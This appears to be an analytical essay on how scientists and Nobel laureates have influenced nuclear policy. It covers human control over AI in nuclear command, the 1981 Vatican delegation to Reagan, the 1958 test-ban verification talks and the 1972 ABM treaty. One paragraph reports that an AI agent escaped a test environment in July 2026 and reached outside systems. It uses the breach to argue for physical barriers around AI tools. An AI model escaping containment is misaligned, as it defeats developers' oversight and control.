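| 2025 | Resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| 2026 | US report | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| 2026 | Russian report | A "decisive role" in the nuclear field generally |
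| 2026 | Indian statement | The decision |

Talks on the wider subject have continued with little result. In June 2026 states and private organisations met in Geneva to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Kimball considered the exchanges inconclusive. At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

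### What a human in the loop would have to do

Governments can agree on human control partly because doing so commits them to little. Kimball calls the principle necessary but clearly insufficient, and complains that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how to put it into practice. The European Leadership Network makes the same criticism of the Biden–Xi statement. RSIS lists questions that resolution 80/23 leaves open, including what counts as oversight and how anyone could be held accountable when the systems are secret. In India, ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

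A vague principle can still be useful. Biden and Xi would probably not have agreed on a technical annex, and a government that has publicly promised human control can expect questions if it later automates a launch. But the principle protects against the crudest danger, a machine that fires by itself. Most of the failures that worry specialists occur earlier, while people are still working out what is happening.

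The European Leadership Network proposes that, at a minimum, decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The first condition is easy to overlook. A leader who reads a summary on paper may not know that software wrote it, and so may have no reason to ask for a second source.

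Other measures would give leaders more time without changing the software. Lower alert levels make a launch take longer to prepare, and hotlines let leaders ask what a strange signal means. If states announce their exercises in advance, fewer signals will look strange. The commentary recommends updating these older tools now, because a treaty like the one proposed in Rome would take years. States could start by voluntarily sharing their principles for human control, and could agree on how to report AI-related incidents. This is sensible, though a hotline helps only if the rival answers truthfully and the leader believes the answer.

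The other main proposal is physical barriers. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. The European Leadership Network says this does not show that an AI model could break into nuclear command, but it treats the breach as a reason not to rely on assurances about how a model will behave. It recommends layers of barriers that keep AI tools away from data and functions they are not authorized to use.

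Outsiders would find most of this hard to verify. Inspectors cannot see whether a general feels free to disagree with a computer, and no government is likely to open its command network to a rival, who might learn how to attack it. The Pugwash specialists thought states should agree on core norms anyway, starting with the rule that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

A government could at least test itself. The European Leadership Network wants fail-safe reviews to examine whether humans can still interrupt or override automated processes, and wants the reviews repeated as the technology changes. Such a review could also measure automation bias if planners fed unannounced false alarms into exercises and counted how often officers confirmed them. Even a failure rate of one in ten would be alarming, by the arithmetic of the invented example. The government would no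 doubt keep the result secret, but it could tell its rivals that it runs such tests, and how often, without revealing anything about its network.

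## What a Nobel laureate's name adds

Most of the laureates who signed the Chicago declaration won their prizes for work unrelated to nuclear policy. Organisers invite them because they may get advice in front of leaders, attract the press, give a text moral standing, and ask questions that specialists have stopped asking each other. A laureate may bring one of these benefits without the others. For example, a president may meet a laureate but ignore the advice, and a chemist may ask the most useful question at a closed meeting that the press never reports.

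### The organisers' reasons

Daniel Holz argued for outsiders' questions by calling the community of nuclear experts insular. People who were in Chicago have described the exchange warmly. *80 Years After Hiroshima*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), quotes the researcher Lynn Eden, who was struck by how closely the participants listened to each other. Scott Sagan, who sat on the organising committee, said that hearing many perspectives helped the group write a better statement. The chemist W. E. Moerner mainly described what he had learned from the arms control experts. Nobody has published an example of a laureate's question that changed a clause of the statement, so we have only the participants' word that the text improved.

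Holz gave University of Chicago Magazine two more reasons: laureates are respected around the world, and they were helping to take the recommendations to the public and "to the people who make the decisions". In a description of the assembly published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the organisers likewise expected laureates and experts together to help it deal directly with policymakers.

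The claim that laureates stand in for the world's conscience is the hardest to defend. Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize are given for discoveries and books, not character. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark each won the physics prize and became enthusiastic supporters of Hitler. Still, many people respect laureates, and an organiser can use that respect whether or not the prize justifies it.

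### The Pope's scientists, 1981–82

A Vatican effort in the early 1980s shows what eminent scientists can achieve once they meet with a head of government. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which advises popes on scientific matters, then had 70 members from many countries, only a few of them Catholic, according to an April 1982 article in Physics Today. In 1980 Pope John Paul II asked the academy's president, the Brazilian biologist Carlos Chagas, to convene a working group on the consequences of nuclear war. Fourteen scientists met at the Vatican on 7 and 8 October 1981 and unanimously approved the main points of a statement. The full text accompanies the *Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani* (1981), which the Pope sent to the president of the UN General Assembly.

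The scientists argued mostly from medicine. They wrote that a one-megaton bomb on a city of about two million people would kill 250,000 and severely injure 500,000. If the area had 18,000 hospital beds, no more than 5,000 would remain relatively undamaged, enough for one per cent of the injured. To show how much care one severely injured patient can need, they described a 20-year-old man with burns in a Boston hospital, who received 140 litres of plasma and six operations and died on the 33rd day. They concluded that since doctors could not treat the victims, prevention was the only remedy, as it is for an epidemic without a cure.

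They also admitted that their credentials did not allow them to discuss security "with expertise". They claimed only that scientists and physicians had a duty to correct leaders' medical assumptions if leaders were planning on mistaken ones. They went slightly beyond this careful position when they called for nuclear arsenals to be "progressively reduced in a balanced way". Knowing what a bomb does to a hospital is not enough to determine what counts as a balance, or whether smaller arsenals make war less likely.

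On 14 December 1981, four scientists took the statement to President Ronald Reagan. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at MIT, led the group. Two members, David Baltimore and Marshall Nirenberg, had won the Nobel prize in medicine, but neither had attended the October meeting in Rome. The fourth, Howard Hiatt, dean of the Harvard School of Public Health, had no Nobel prize. In an oral history for Web of Stories, Hiatt recalled that he had been asked to write the paper and that, as the only physician present, he delivered the message to Reagan.

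A gunman had shot Reagan that March. According to Physics Today, Hiatt told him that a dozen patients in his condition arriving together would have overwhelmed the hospital that treated him, though Hiatt later remembered saying three or four. A bomb over the White House would also have destroyed the hospital. Reagan agreed that preventing nuclear war was extremely important, but said that the United States had to negotiate from a position of strength, which it lacked.

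Weisskopf said the visit lasted about 15 minutes and that the president did not ask the scientists to sit down. The Harvard Crimson's *Hiatt Meets Reagan on Nuclear Threat* (1981), published the next day, gives 20 minutes. In that report, Baltimore said Reagan had accepted the message as a "statement of moral concern" and had offered no specific policy in reply. The delegation had access and moral standing, and Hiatt recalled that the visit made headlines. But moral standing may have made the advice easier to set aside, because Reagan could share the concern without reconsidering any weapon.

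The Pope sent other teams to Moscow, London, Paris and the United Nations, as The Georgia Bulletin's *Vatican Delegates Visit Reagan* (1981) reported. Leonid Brezhnev, Margaret Thatcher and François Mitterrand gave their visitors more time than Reagan had, according to Weisskopf, and the receptions in Moscow and Paris were warmer. Brezhnev said his government was willing to work further with the Vatican on the issue. He had his own reasons, since the Soviet Union was campaigning against new American missiles in Europe. Later in the decade, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Reagan sought the Pope's support for missile defence while Soviet officials lobbied him to condemn it. Both governments evidently thought the Pope's moral standing would help their side.

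The Pope's standing also did much more than any prize to secure these visits. Four scientists with two Nobel prizes between them might not have reached Reagan on their own, and Hiatt and Weisskopf would probably have got their 15 minutes without the laureates. In a letter to scientists published by the Vatican (1982), John Paul II wrote that the visits were meant to make the study's results known, and by that modest measure they succeeded.

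In September 1982 the Academy assembled presidents of national scientific academies and other scientists, who presented a *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982) to the Pope on the 24th. Crisis Magazine's *Statement by Religious Leaders* reports that 36 academies took part through their presidents or representatives. Scientists from the French, American and Soviet academies later joined Hiatt and Weisskopf to explain the text to a group of religious leaders. The academies brought a different source of authority, because an academy can claim to represent a country's scientists in a way that a single prizewinner can't. Rival governments could also hear the same warning from their own institutions.

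The organisers still wanted individual names. According to the National Library of Medicine's catalogue, Hiatt sent the finished declaration to Nirenberg and asked him to sign it as a member of the Pontifical Academy, assuring him that the scientists had been virtually unanimous. Like the laureates who added their names after the Chicago assembly, Nirenberg could accept or refuse the text but was too late to change it.

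### The same paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) directly measured how a laureate's name affects reviewers. The experiment used a finance paper by two members of the research team: Vernon Smith, who won the economics prize in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

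The main comparison covers 313 reviews from people whose invitation did not mention an author. A famous name in the invitation might have attracted a different kind of reviewer.

| Name on the paper | Reviews | Advised rejection | Advised acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although the data were the same. These reviewers had the whole paper and were supposed to judge that, unlike a busy reader, who can reasonably treat a good record as some evidence of quality. Huber and colleagues attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the reader has not checked.

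This finding applies only in part to declarations. The experiment tested one paper and one laureate, who was writing close to his own field. Readers have less reason to be impressed by a chemist's opinion of missile defence, and a minister has advisers and interests that a reviewer does not. Prestige also does not always have such an effect. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts and varied the author's country and university in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. An author's personal fame may matter more than their country or university.

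In a separate comparison, Huber and colleagues varied whether the invitation to review named an author. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, against 30.7 per cent when it named nobody. A laureate's name on an invitation probably also helps organisers attract people to a meeting.

The halo effect complicates Holz's argument about outsiders, however. Laureates may be unafraid to challenge specialists, but specialists impressed by laureates may hesitate to tell them that an idea is poor. An organiser could guard against this by collecting anonymous written proposals, as in the Delphi method, and revealing who wrote each one only after the group has judged it.

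### When scientists take sides

Signers can also lose some trust. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, and so did 81 American laureates. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how the endorsement affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021 he recruited 4,260 American adults and showed half a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design. He compared the answers of the 3,885 who supported either Biden or Donald Trump.

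Among Trump's supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered confidence that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the gap between them and Biden's supporters when neither group had read about it. Zhang also offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Reading about the endorsement reduced the share of Trump's supporters who asked for the article from *Nature* from 37 to 23 per cent. It increased Biden's supporters' trust in the journal only slightly, and it did not measurably change anyone's opinion of the two candidates.

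Zhang also found a smaller loss of trust in American scientists generally. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed his data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and confirmed the damage to the journal, but found weaker evidence for the wider effect. Zhang did not test how long either effect would last.

The participants in Chicago and Rome asked for policies rather than votes for a candidate, which is probably safer for their credibility. Zhang contrasts his result with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility. *Endorsements vs. information*, a 2025 paper, offers similar evidence. It reports that in October 2020 an endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious disease specialist, raised people's intention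 to take a COVID vaccine by 5.5 percentage points, with no difference between the parties. However, Fauci was recommending something in his own field.

A policy declaration may still look partisan because of who signs it. The Chicago and Rome declarations appeared while Trump was president, and 81 laureates had publicly endorsed Biden against him. Trump's officials might reasonably suspect a text that presents laureates as the world's conscience, even if none of its signatories were among the 81. No experiment has tested this. An organiser who wants such officials to read the text would do well to recruit some signatories they already trust.

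### How easily governments can answer

Even if a declaration wins over the public, a government can reply. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested how well such replies work. They surveyed 1,219 Americans about joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the Rome participants later invoked. Some respondents first read one of three arguments the US government had made against the treaty. Others read a message about the views of a social group, and a control group read neither.

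Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, repeated the analysis with the original data and obtained the same results. In the control group, 72 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men supported joining. The messages reduced support as follows:

| Message against joining the treaty | Fall in support, percentage points |
|---|---|
| It has weak verification and enforcement | 19 |
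| The country needs its weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | 17 |
| Views of a social group | 10 |
| It would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 8 |

Each figure could easily be several points too high or too low, so the order of the messages is uncertain. None of the messages did much to change people's dislike of nuclear weapons, but people became less sure about this particular treaty.

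Herzog and colleagues did not test a message from a laureate, and all of their messages argued against the treaty, so their experiment is weak evidence about whether a laureate can persuade anyone. Its results do suggest that public support for a specific measure is fragile. A declaration that only expresses alarm will mostly reach people who already agree with it. A good answer to the objection about verification may do more to keep public support for a measure after officials argue against it than another fifty signatures would.

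### Experts outside their field

The usual objection to laureates' declarations is that a prize in one field gives no authority in another. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's 2019 article "Epistemic Trespassing" describes experts who pass judgement on questions in a field where they are not competent. They may lack that field's evidence or the skill to weigh it. Success in their own subject can also make them overconfident, because they don't know what they have missed.

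One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the chemistry prize and later the Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear tests. Pauling remained a great chemist, but he went on to promote large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer, and medical trials did not support his claims. A physics laureate can explain how a warhead works, but judging whether Russian planners would be reassured if American missiles came off high alert requires knowledge of history, politics and military habits.

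The organisers reply that specialists supply the content. Experts briefed the laureates in Chicago and worked on the text with them, just as a physician wrote the paper that Baltimore and Nirenberg took to the White House. This is a good reply where the specialists agree, because the laureates are then acting like a sensible layperson who trusts doctors' advice and passes it on.

That reply is much weaker where specialists disagree. They disagree, for example, about whether the test-ban treaty, which the Chicago signatories want in force, would make a nuclear catastrophe less likely. Laureates have no special skill for resolving that dispute, and their signatures can make one side look like settled knowledge.

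Another defence is that the central question is moral. Specialists may estimate the chance of a nuclear war, but they have no special authority to decide what chance is acceptable. This is true, but laureates have no more authority on that question than anyone else, so the same defence would equally support a petition signed by nurses and bus drivers.

The objection also applies to people other than laureates. Ballantyne points out that many questions belong to several fields at once, including many in nuclear policy. A strategist who assumes that a country could recover from a "limited" attack is trespassing on medicine. The Pontifical Academy's scientists were correcting a mistake of this kind, and they were within their expertise as long as they kept to that correction. A declaration would be easier to trust if its signatories indicated which clauses they could vouch for from their own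 work and which they had accepted on others' advice.

### Laureates who work on AI

Some laureates are specialists in AI. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. In the same year Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shared the chemistry prize for an AI system that predicts protein structures. Both speak as experts when they explain how AI systems learn or why they are hard to control.

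Laureates' expertise doesn't extend equally to everything they are asked about. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because software would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals are still training them. He knew the software very well, but the prediction also depended on how hospitals work, what else radiologists do, and who is liable for a mistake. A forecast that AI will escape human control similarly depends on what companies and governments do, not only on the technology.

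Hinton and Hassabis also differ in their interests. Hassabis has the same inside knowledge, and the same conflict of interest, as the AI company staff who attended the Rome assembly. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, has less at stake and probably less inside knowledge. Neither can report an agreed finding, the way the Pontifical Academy's scientists could on burns and hospital beds. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks their warnings are badly exaggerated.

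In 2023 Hinton and Hassabis both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton also signed both of the main AI appeals of 2025, which made more specific requests, but Hassabis signed neither.

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 public figures, including ten laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The deadline makes it easy to check whether governments have done so. The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments, though the organisers suggested some, including a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI. Most of the ten laureates had won their prizes for something other than AI, so the objection about speaking outside their field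 applies to them much as it does to the Chicago signatories. But their main request is that governments negotiate, and supporting that takes less technical knowledge than supporting a particular limit.

A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban was to last until there was broad scientific consensus that such systems could be built safely, and strong public support for building them. Hinton and several other laureates signed, but the organisers also recruited signatories from well outside science, including Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist.

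If Zhang's results are a guide, a list that includes both Rice and Bannon is harder to dismiss as partisan than one made up only of scientists. That mix doesn't make the signatories better informed about AI. The condition about scientific consensus would still leave the central judgement to specialists, and Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that somebody would have to decide whose views count towards a consensus.

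## How scientists' advice reached governments on the test ban and missile defence

Scientists most plausibly changed nuclear policy during the Cold War, and few of those cases depended on famous signatures. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defence, and in 1986 a private agreement put American seismometers around a Soviet test site. Scientists from both sides had discussed each idea before their governments accepted it, but it is much harder to establish whether the governments would have done the same without them.

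### From the meeting room to the office

Scientists' advice reached governments fastest when a participant also worked for one. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists Jerome Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty among the members of a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control from around 1960. President Kennedy soon made Wiesner his science adviser and Bundy his national security adviser, which brought the seminar's ideas into the White House. Evangelista, a political scientist, thinks Soviet leaders respected scientists and listened to them readily, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention.

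Participants who held no office could report privately to people who did. In 1960, after exchanging letters with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, Leo Szilard corresponded with the Soviet Academy of Sciences about informal talks between American and Soviet scientists, though he left the arrangements to others. He also corresponded about these plans with William Foster, then a company executive, who a year later became the first head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Szilard and Foster, 1960). Pugwash reported more formally, sending the proceedings of its closed sessions at Dubrovnik in 1963 to heads of state.

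A private report can easily fail to reach the right reader. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalled that an early report on missile defence had little influence, partly because of its level of secrecy. He had assumed that important officials would have the clearances to read it.

Conversation could work better. In *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, the American strategist Donald Brennan (1963) describes a 1962 lunch with the Soviet general Nikolai Talensky. Talensky remarked that a commander facing defeat might use his nuclear weapons without permission. Brennan suggested fitting the weapons with locks that only a distant headquarters could open, as the United States had just decided to do with some of its own.

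Talensky and two other Soviet participants showed little interest. The physicist Lev Artsimovich saw the idea's weakness in less than a minute: the headquarters would become an attractive target. He left with Brennan's sketch in his pocket. Brennan was confident Artsimovich would take the idea home, but could not tell whether anyone there would act on it.

Governments also ask scientists for technical help, usually to find out whether they could detect cheating on a proposed treaty. Scientists can also put pressure on governments through the public, as they did by explaining the dangers of radioactive fallout. More unusually, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists advised the Soviet government on how to influence American politics. In remarks that Evangelista quotes, he told his hosts in Moscow in April 1985 that if both countries began to disarm, Americans would stop supporting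 President Reagan's missile defence programme.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

By 1958 fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular in many countries, but the American government would not sign a ban it could not verify. Experts from East and West therefore met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August to work out how to detect secret tests. Herbert Scoville recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an inside account written for the CIA, that the Soviet side first tried to get a promise that testing would end if the conference succeeded. The Western delegates insisted on discussing only technical questions, and the Soviet delegates gave way after a day's delay.

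The experts agreed on four ways to detect an explosion: sound waves in air or water, radioactive debris, radio signals and seismic waves. The first three work well for most tests above ground or in the sea. A deep underground explosion usually leaves only seismic waves to detect at a distance, and earthquakes produce those too.

One way to tell an explosion from an earthquake is the direction of the first ground movement. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. The experts wanted at least five stations to receive a clear first signal from each event. Small explosions produce weak signals, so a network that could identify them would need stations close together.

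This requirement led to very different estimates. To detect explosions of one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT), the Western delegates calculated that the world would need about 650 stations, while the Soviet side proposed 100. The West then suggested designing the network for explosions of five kilotons, which lowered its estimate to between 160 and 170 stations. The Soviet estimate was 130. Shortly before the talks ended, the Soviet delegates accepted the Western number, which meant 15 to 20 stations on their own territory with at least 30 staff each. The total of 170 to 180 in the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* presumably includes the ten or so ships that the experts also recommended.

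Even this network would leave between 20 and 100 events a year that might be either earthquakes or explosions of five kilotons or more, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the experts expected each team to search 40 to 80 square miles for mine shafts, tunnels and signs of heavy transport. To prove a violation, the inspectors might have to drill hundreds of feet down for a radioactive sample.

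The conference offers unusually direct evidence of scientists changing one another's positions. When the Soviet delegates presented theoretical figures for the distance at which sound waves could reveal a test, three Western scientists worked overnight on data from more than 200 observations and showed that the real distances were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted their conclusions with minor changes. On another occasion, the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov had said that the experimental evidence must be wrong because it contradicted his theories.

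The Soviet delegates held out for weeks against using aircraft to collect debris, apparently while they waited for instructions from Moscow. They eventually agreed that a country's own aircraft could collect it with foreign observers on board. Scoville saw this as a political concession. He thought the Western case was technically strong but succeeded because Moscow wanted an agreement.

The Geneva experts' report made a treaty look possible, and Eisenhower promptly said that the United States was prepared to negotiate a suspension of tests and a control system based on the report. Treaty talks opened that October. Eisenhower also had a military reason for interest. His scientific advisers had already told him of their April conclusion that a lasting halt after the current American tests would preserve a technical lead for several years.

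### The dispute over earthquakes

The experts had relied heavily on data from a single underground explosion, the American Rainier test of September 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, and the results suggested that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. James Killian, the president's science adviser, explained the findings at a meeting of senior officials. James Fisk, the physicist who had led the Western experts at Geneva, told the meeting that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

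The Americans had little choice but to bring this evidence to the negotiations, although doing so made them appear to go back on an agreed report. When experts from both countries debated the evidence in 1959, they interpreted it along national lines, according to a history in Physics Today. The Americans kept stressing the limits of any monitoring system and raised the possibility that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity.

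This episode complicates the usual story of scientists leading reluctant politicians towards a treaty. The Americans were right to report the new measurements, because a treaty based on false confidence might have collapsed the first time a tremor looked suspicious. But each new way of cheating that experts described also helped people who opposed a ban for other reasons, and experts could always think of more.

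The American and Soviet governments tried to settle the matter with joint research. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), the Americans offered in July 1960 to contribute old nuclear devices to a common pool for seismic experiments and to let Soviet inspectors look inside them. This would have revealed secrets to their main enemy that the Americans kept from most of their allies. The Soviet negotiator called the offer a step forward but refused to contribute any devices, and the Americans would not create the pool alone.

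### Black boxes and the inspection gap

In September 1962 Pugwash participants discussed a way to get better seismic data with fewer foreigners on Soviet soil. The Federation of American Scientists reported that three American and three Soviet scientists drew up a statement proposing a large system of automatic recording stations. Each station would be a sealed "black box" that recorded seismic waves. An international authority would periodically receive the boxes, check them for tampering and analyse the records.

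The United States had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed posts. The Pugwash meeting added a common proposal from scientists on both sides. By December the Soviet government was offering to accept three black boxes on its territory. A British minister replied that such stations could help under certain conditions but could not identify every event, so some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

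The quick adoption of the idea is good evidence that Pugwash affected Soviet policy. The proposal was specific, the scientists put it in writing, and the Soviet government made a similar offer within three months. We still don't know who took the proposal to the Soviet leadership, or whether officials had approved it before the scientists signed.

The number of inspections was harder to settle. The Soviet Union proposed three a year in July 1960, according to Jacobson and Stein. It later rejected international inspection altogether, then returned to three in late 1962. The Americans asked for ten to twelve, then ten, and finally seven, according to the March 1963 article *Towards a Test Ban*. People have wondered ever since why the two sides did not compromise on five.

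To illustrate what the gap meant, suppose the network recorded 60 doubtful events in a year, the middle of the experts' 1958 range, and inspectors chose at random which ones to visit.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of one secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 8% | 36% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |

Real inspectors would have a better chance of catching a violation, because they would choose the most suspicious events and better instruments would leave fewer doubtful ones. But they might visit the right place and find no proof. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, although neither number would guarantee that a cheat was caught. A government might still decide not to risk cheating, especially if exposure would free its rival to resume testing.

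Informal contacts may have made the gap harder to close. In the autumn of 1962 Wiesner discussed inspections with Evgeny Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at Geneva in 1958. Khrushchev came to believe that the Americans would accept about three inspections, and he felt deceived when they asked for more. Wiesner maintained that he had only suggested how the two sides might begin bargaining towards a higher number. Unofficial advisers can explore compromises because they commit nobody, but the other side may mistake their suggestions for offers.

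### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Governments could monitor these from outside each other's territory, so they didn't need an agreement on inspectors or black boxes. Each side could also continue to develop weapons through underground tests, and the United States conducted one on 13 September 1963, weeks after it signed.

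British Pugwash (2025) says that the 1962 meeting and the international discussions that followed influenced the signing of the treaty. The claim is plausible, but the black-box evidence does not fully support it. The boxes were meant to verify a ban on underground tests. They may have helped keep the talks going during the winter, but the governments were able to reach a final agreement because they left underground tests out of the treaty.

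The 1958 experts had made a partial ban easier to defend by establishing that most tests above ground were detectable. But they had also shown how difficult it was to check an underground ban. Their work may therefore have influenced which tests governments agreed to stop more than whether they reached an agreement.

Pugwash met again in Dubrovnik that September. A working group proposed that the three powers share their records of explosions and earthquakes, and that specialists from several nations run an international seismic station. The Pugwash proceedings describe these as steps towards including underground tests in the test ban. Foreign scientists did not begin monitoring a Soviet test site from close by until 1986.

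### The argument against missile defence

The American army began designing a defence against ballistic missiles in the 1950s. According to an interview in the archive of WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, the system followed the pattern of the army's air defences. But nuclear weapons had changed what counted as a successful defence. Ruina (1986), in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina*, contrasted defence against nuclear attack with defence against conventional bombers. A country that shoots down ten per cent of conventional bombers on every raid can gradually defeat the attacking force, since 100 bombers fall to 90 for the second raid and 81 for the third, but a nuclear attacker may need only one bomber to destroy a city.

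Jack Ruina, an engineer who had directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wrote a paper with Gell-Mann for the January 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. They argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would add weapons to overcome the other's defence. The biologist Matthew Meselson had already contributed a paper on missile defence and international relations at the earlier Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik.

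In a hypothetical example, Country B has 100 warheads and thinks all of them must be able to reach Country A to deter an attack. Country A builds 100 interceptors, each with an even chance of destroying one warhead.

| Situation | Warheads launched by B | Average number stopped | Average number that reach A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has no defence | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A builds 100 interceptors | 100 | 50 | 50 |
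| B adds 50 warheads | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| B fears that every interceptor will work and adds 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |

In the third row, A is as vulnerable as before, and both countries have spent money. In the fourth, A is worse off than if it had never built a defence. B cannot safely test A's interceptors, so it may well assume they work better than they do. A will then see 200 warheads aimed at it and may order more interceptors.

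If an interceptor costs c and has a probability p of stopping a warhead, A pays c/p on average to stop one warhead, and B pays w to replace it. A gains an advantage in the spending race only if c/p is less than w. With the even chance in the example, an interceptor would have to cost less than half as much as a warhead. An attacker can also use decoys, which cost less than warheads.

The same defence becomes much more effective if A strikes first. Suppose A destroys 80 of B's warheads on the ground and B retaliates with the other 20. A can now fire five interceptors at each. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently, each warhead has about a three per cent chance (0.5^5) of getting through. On average fewer than one of the 20 will arrive, and there is a 53 per cent chance that none will. In a crisis B would have reason to worry that A was about to attack, and might fire first, so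 a defence that hardly helps against a full attack can still make war more likely.

These results depend on B insisting that the same number of warheads get through, and on interceptors being fairly expensive and unreliable. A government might also value stopping even 50 warheads, since that would save millions of people. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, objects to the broader claim that American restraint leads other countries to show restraint. It argues that this claim has gone largely unchallenged because few people know the history of the Soviet–American arms race. That history gives the objection some support, since both countries added thousands of warheads after 1972 even though neither faced a large missile defence.

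### From Udaipur to the 1972 treaty

Soviet participants did not accept the argument at first. According to British Pugwash, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov maintained at Udaipur that the Soviet Union should have a defence. This was a natural position for a country that had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and was already building a system around Moscow.

The discussion continued in a smaller Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, which Doty led on the American side and Evangelista describes as an offshoot of Pugwash. With members from only two countries, the group could return to a single subject over several years, which a large annual conference could not easily do. American participants also took the argument to Washington. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, Gell-Mann recalled that colleagues he identifies as George, Paul and Carl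 spoke to fairly senior officials. He remembered that the idea of banning large defences around cities "caught hold a little bit in both governments".

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. (Gell-Mann remembers the meeting as being in 1965.) Kosygin rejected the argument. By McNamara's later account, he grew angry and said that defending one's country was moral and attacking another was not. After three years of discussion among scientists, Kosygin was evidently still unpersuaded, or unwilling to tell an American that he agreed.

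In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two small defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Gell-Mann liked the American choice to protect a missile base, because a country that can still retaliate after an attack has less reason to fire early. The Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow, although he thought defending cities was destabilising.

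One possible explanation for the change since Glassboro is that Soviet scientists came to accept the American argument and persuaded their leaders. Millionshchikov, who had defended missile defence in 1964, seems to have moved in that direction. In September 1972 a draft memorandum in his papers, written for the leaders of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, credited Pugwash with proposals that governments had later used in treaties. Evangelista found that Millionshchikov counted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defence, among those treaties.

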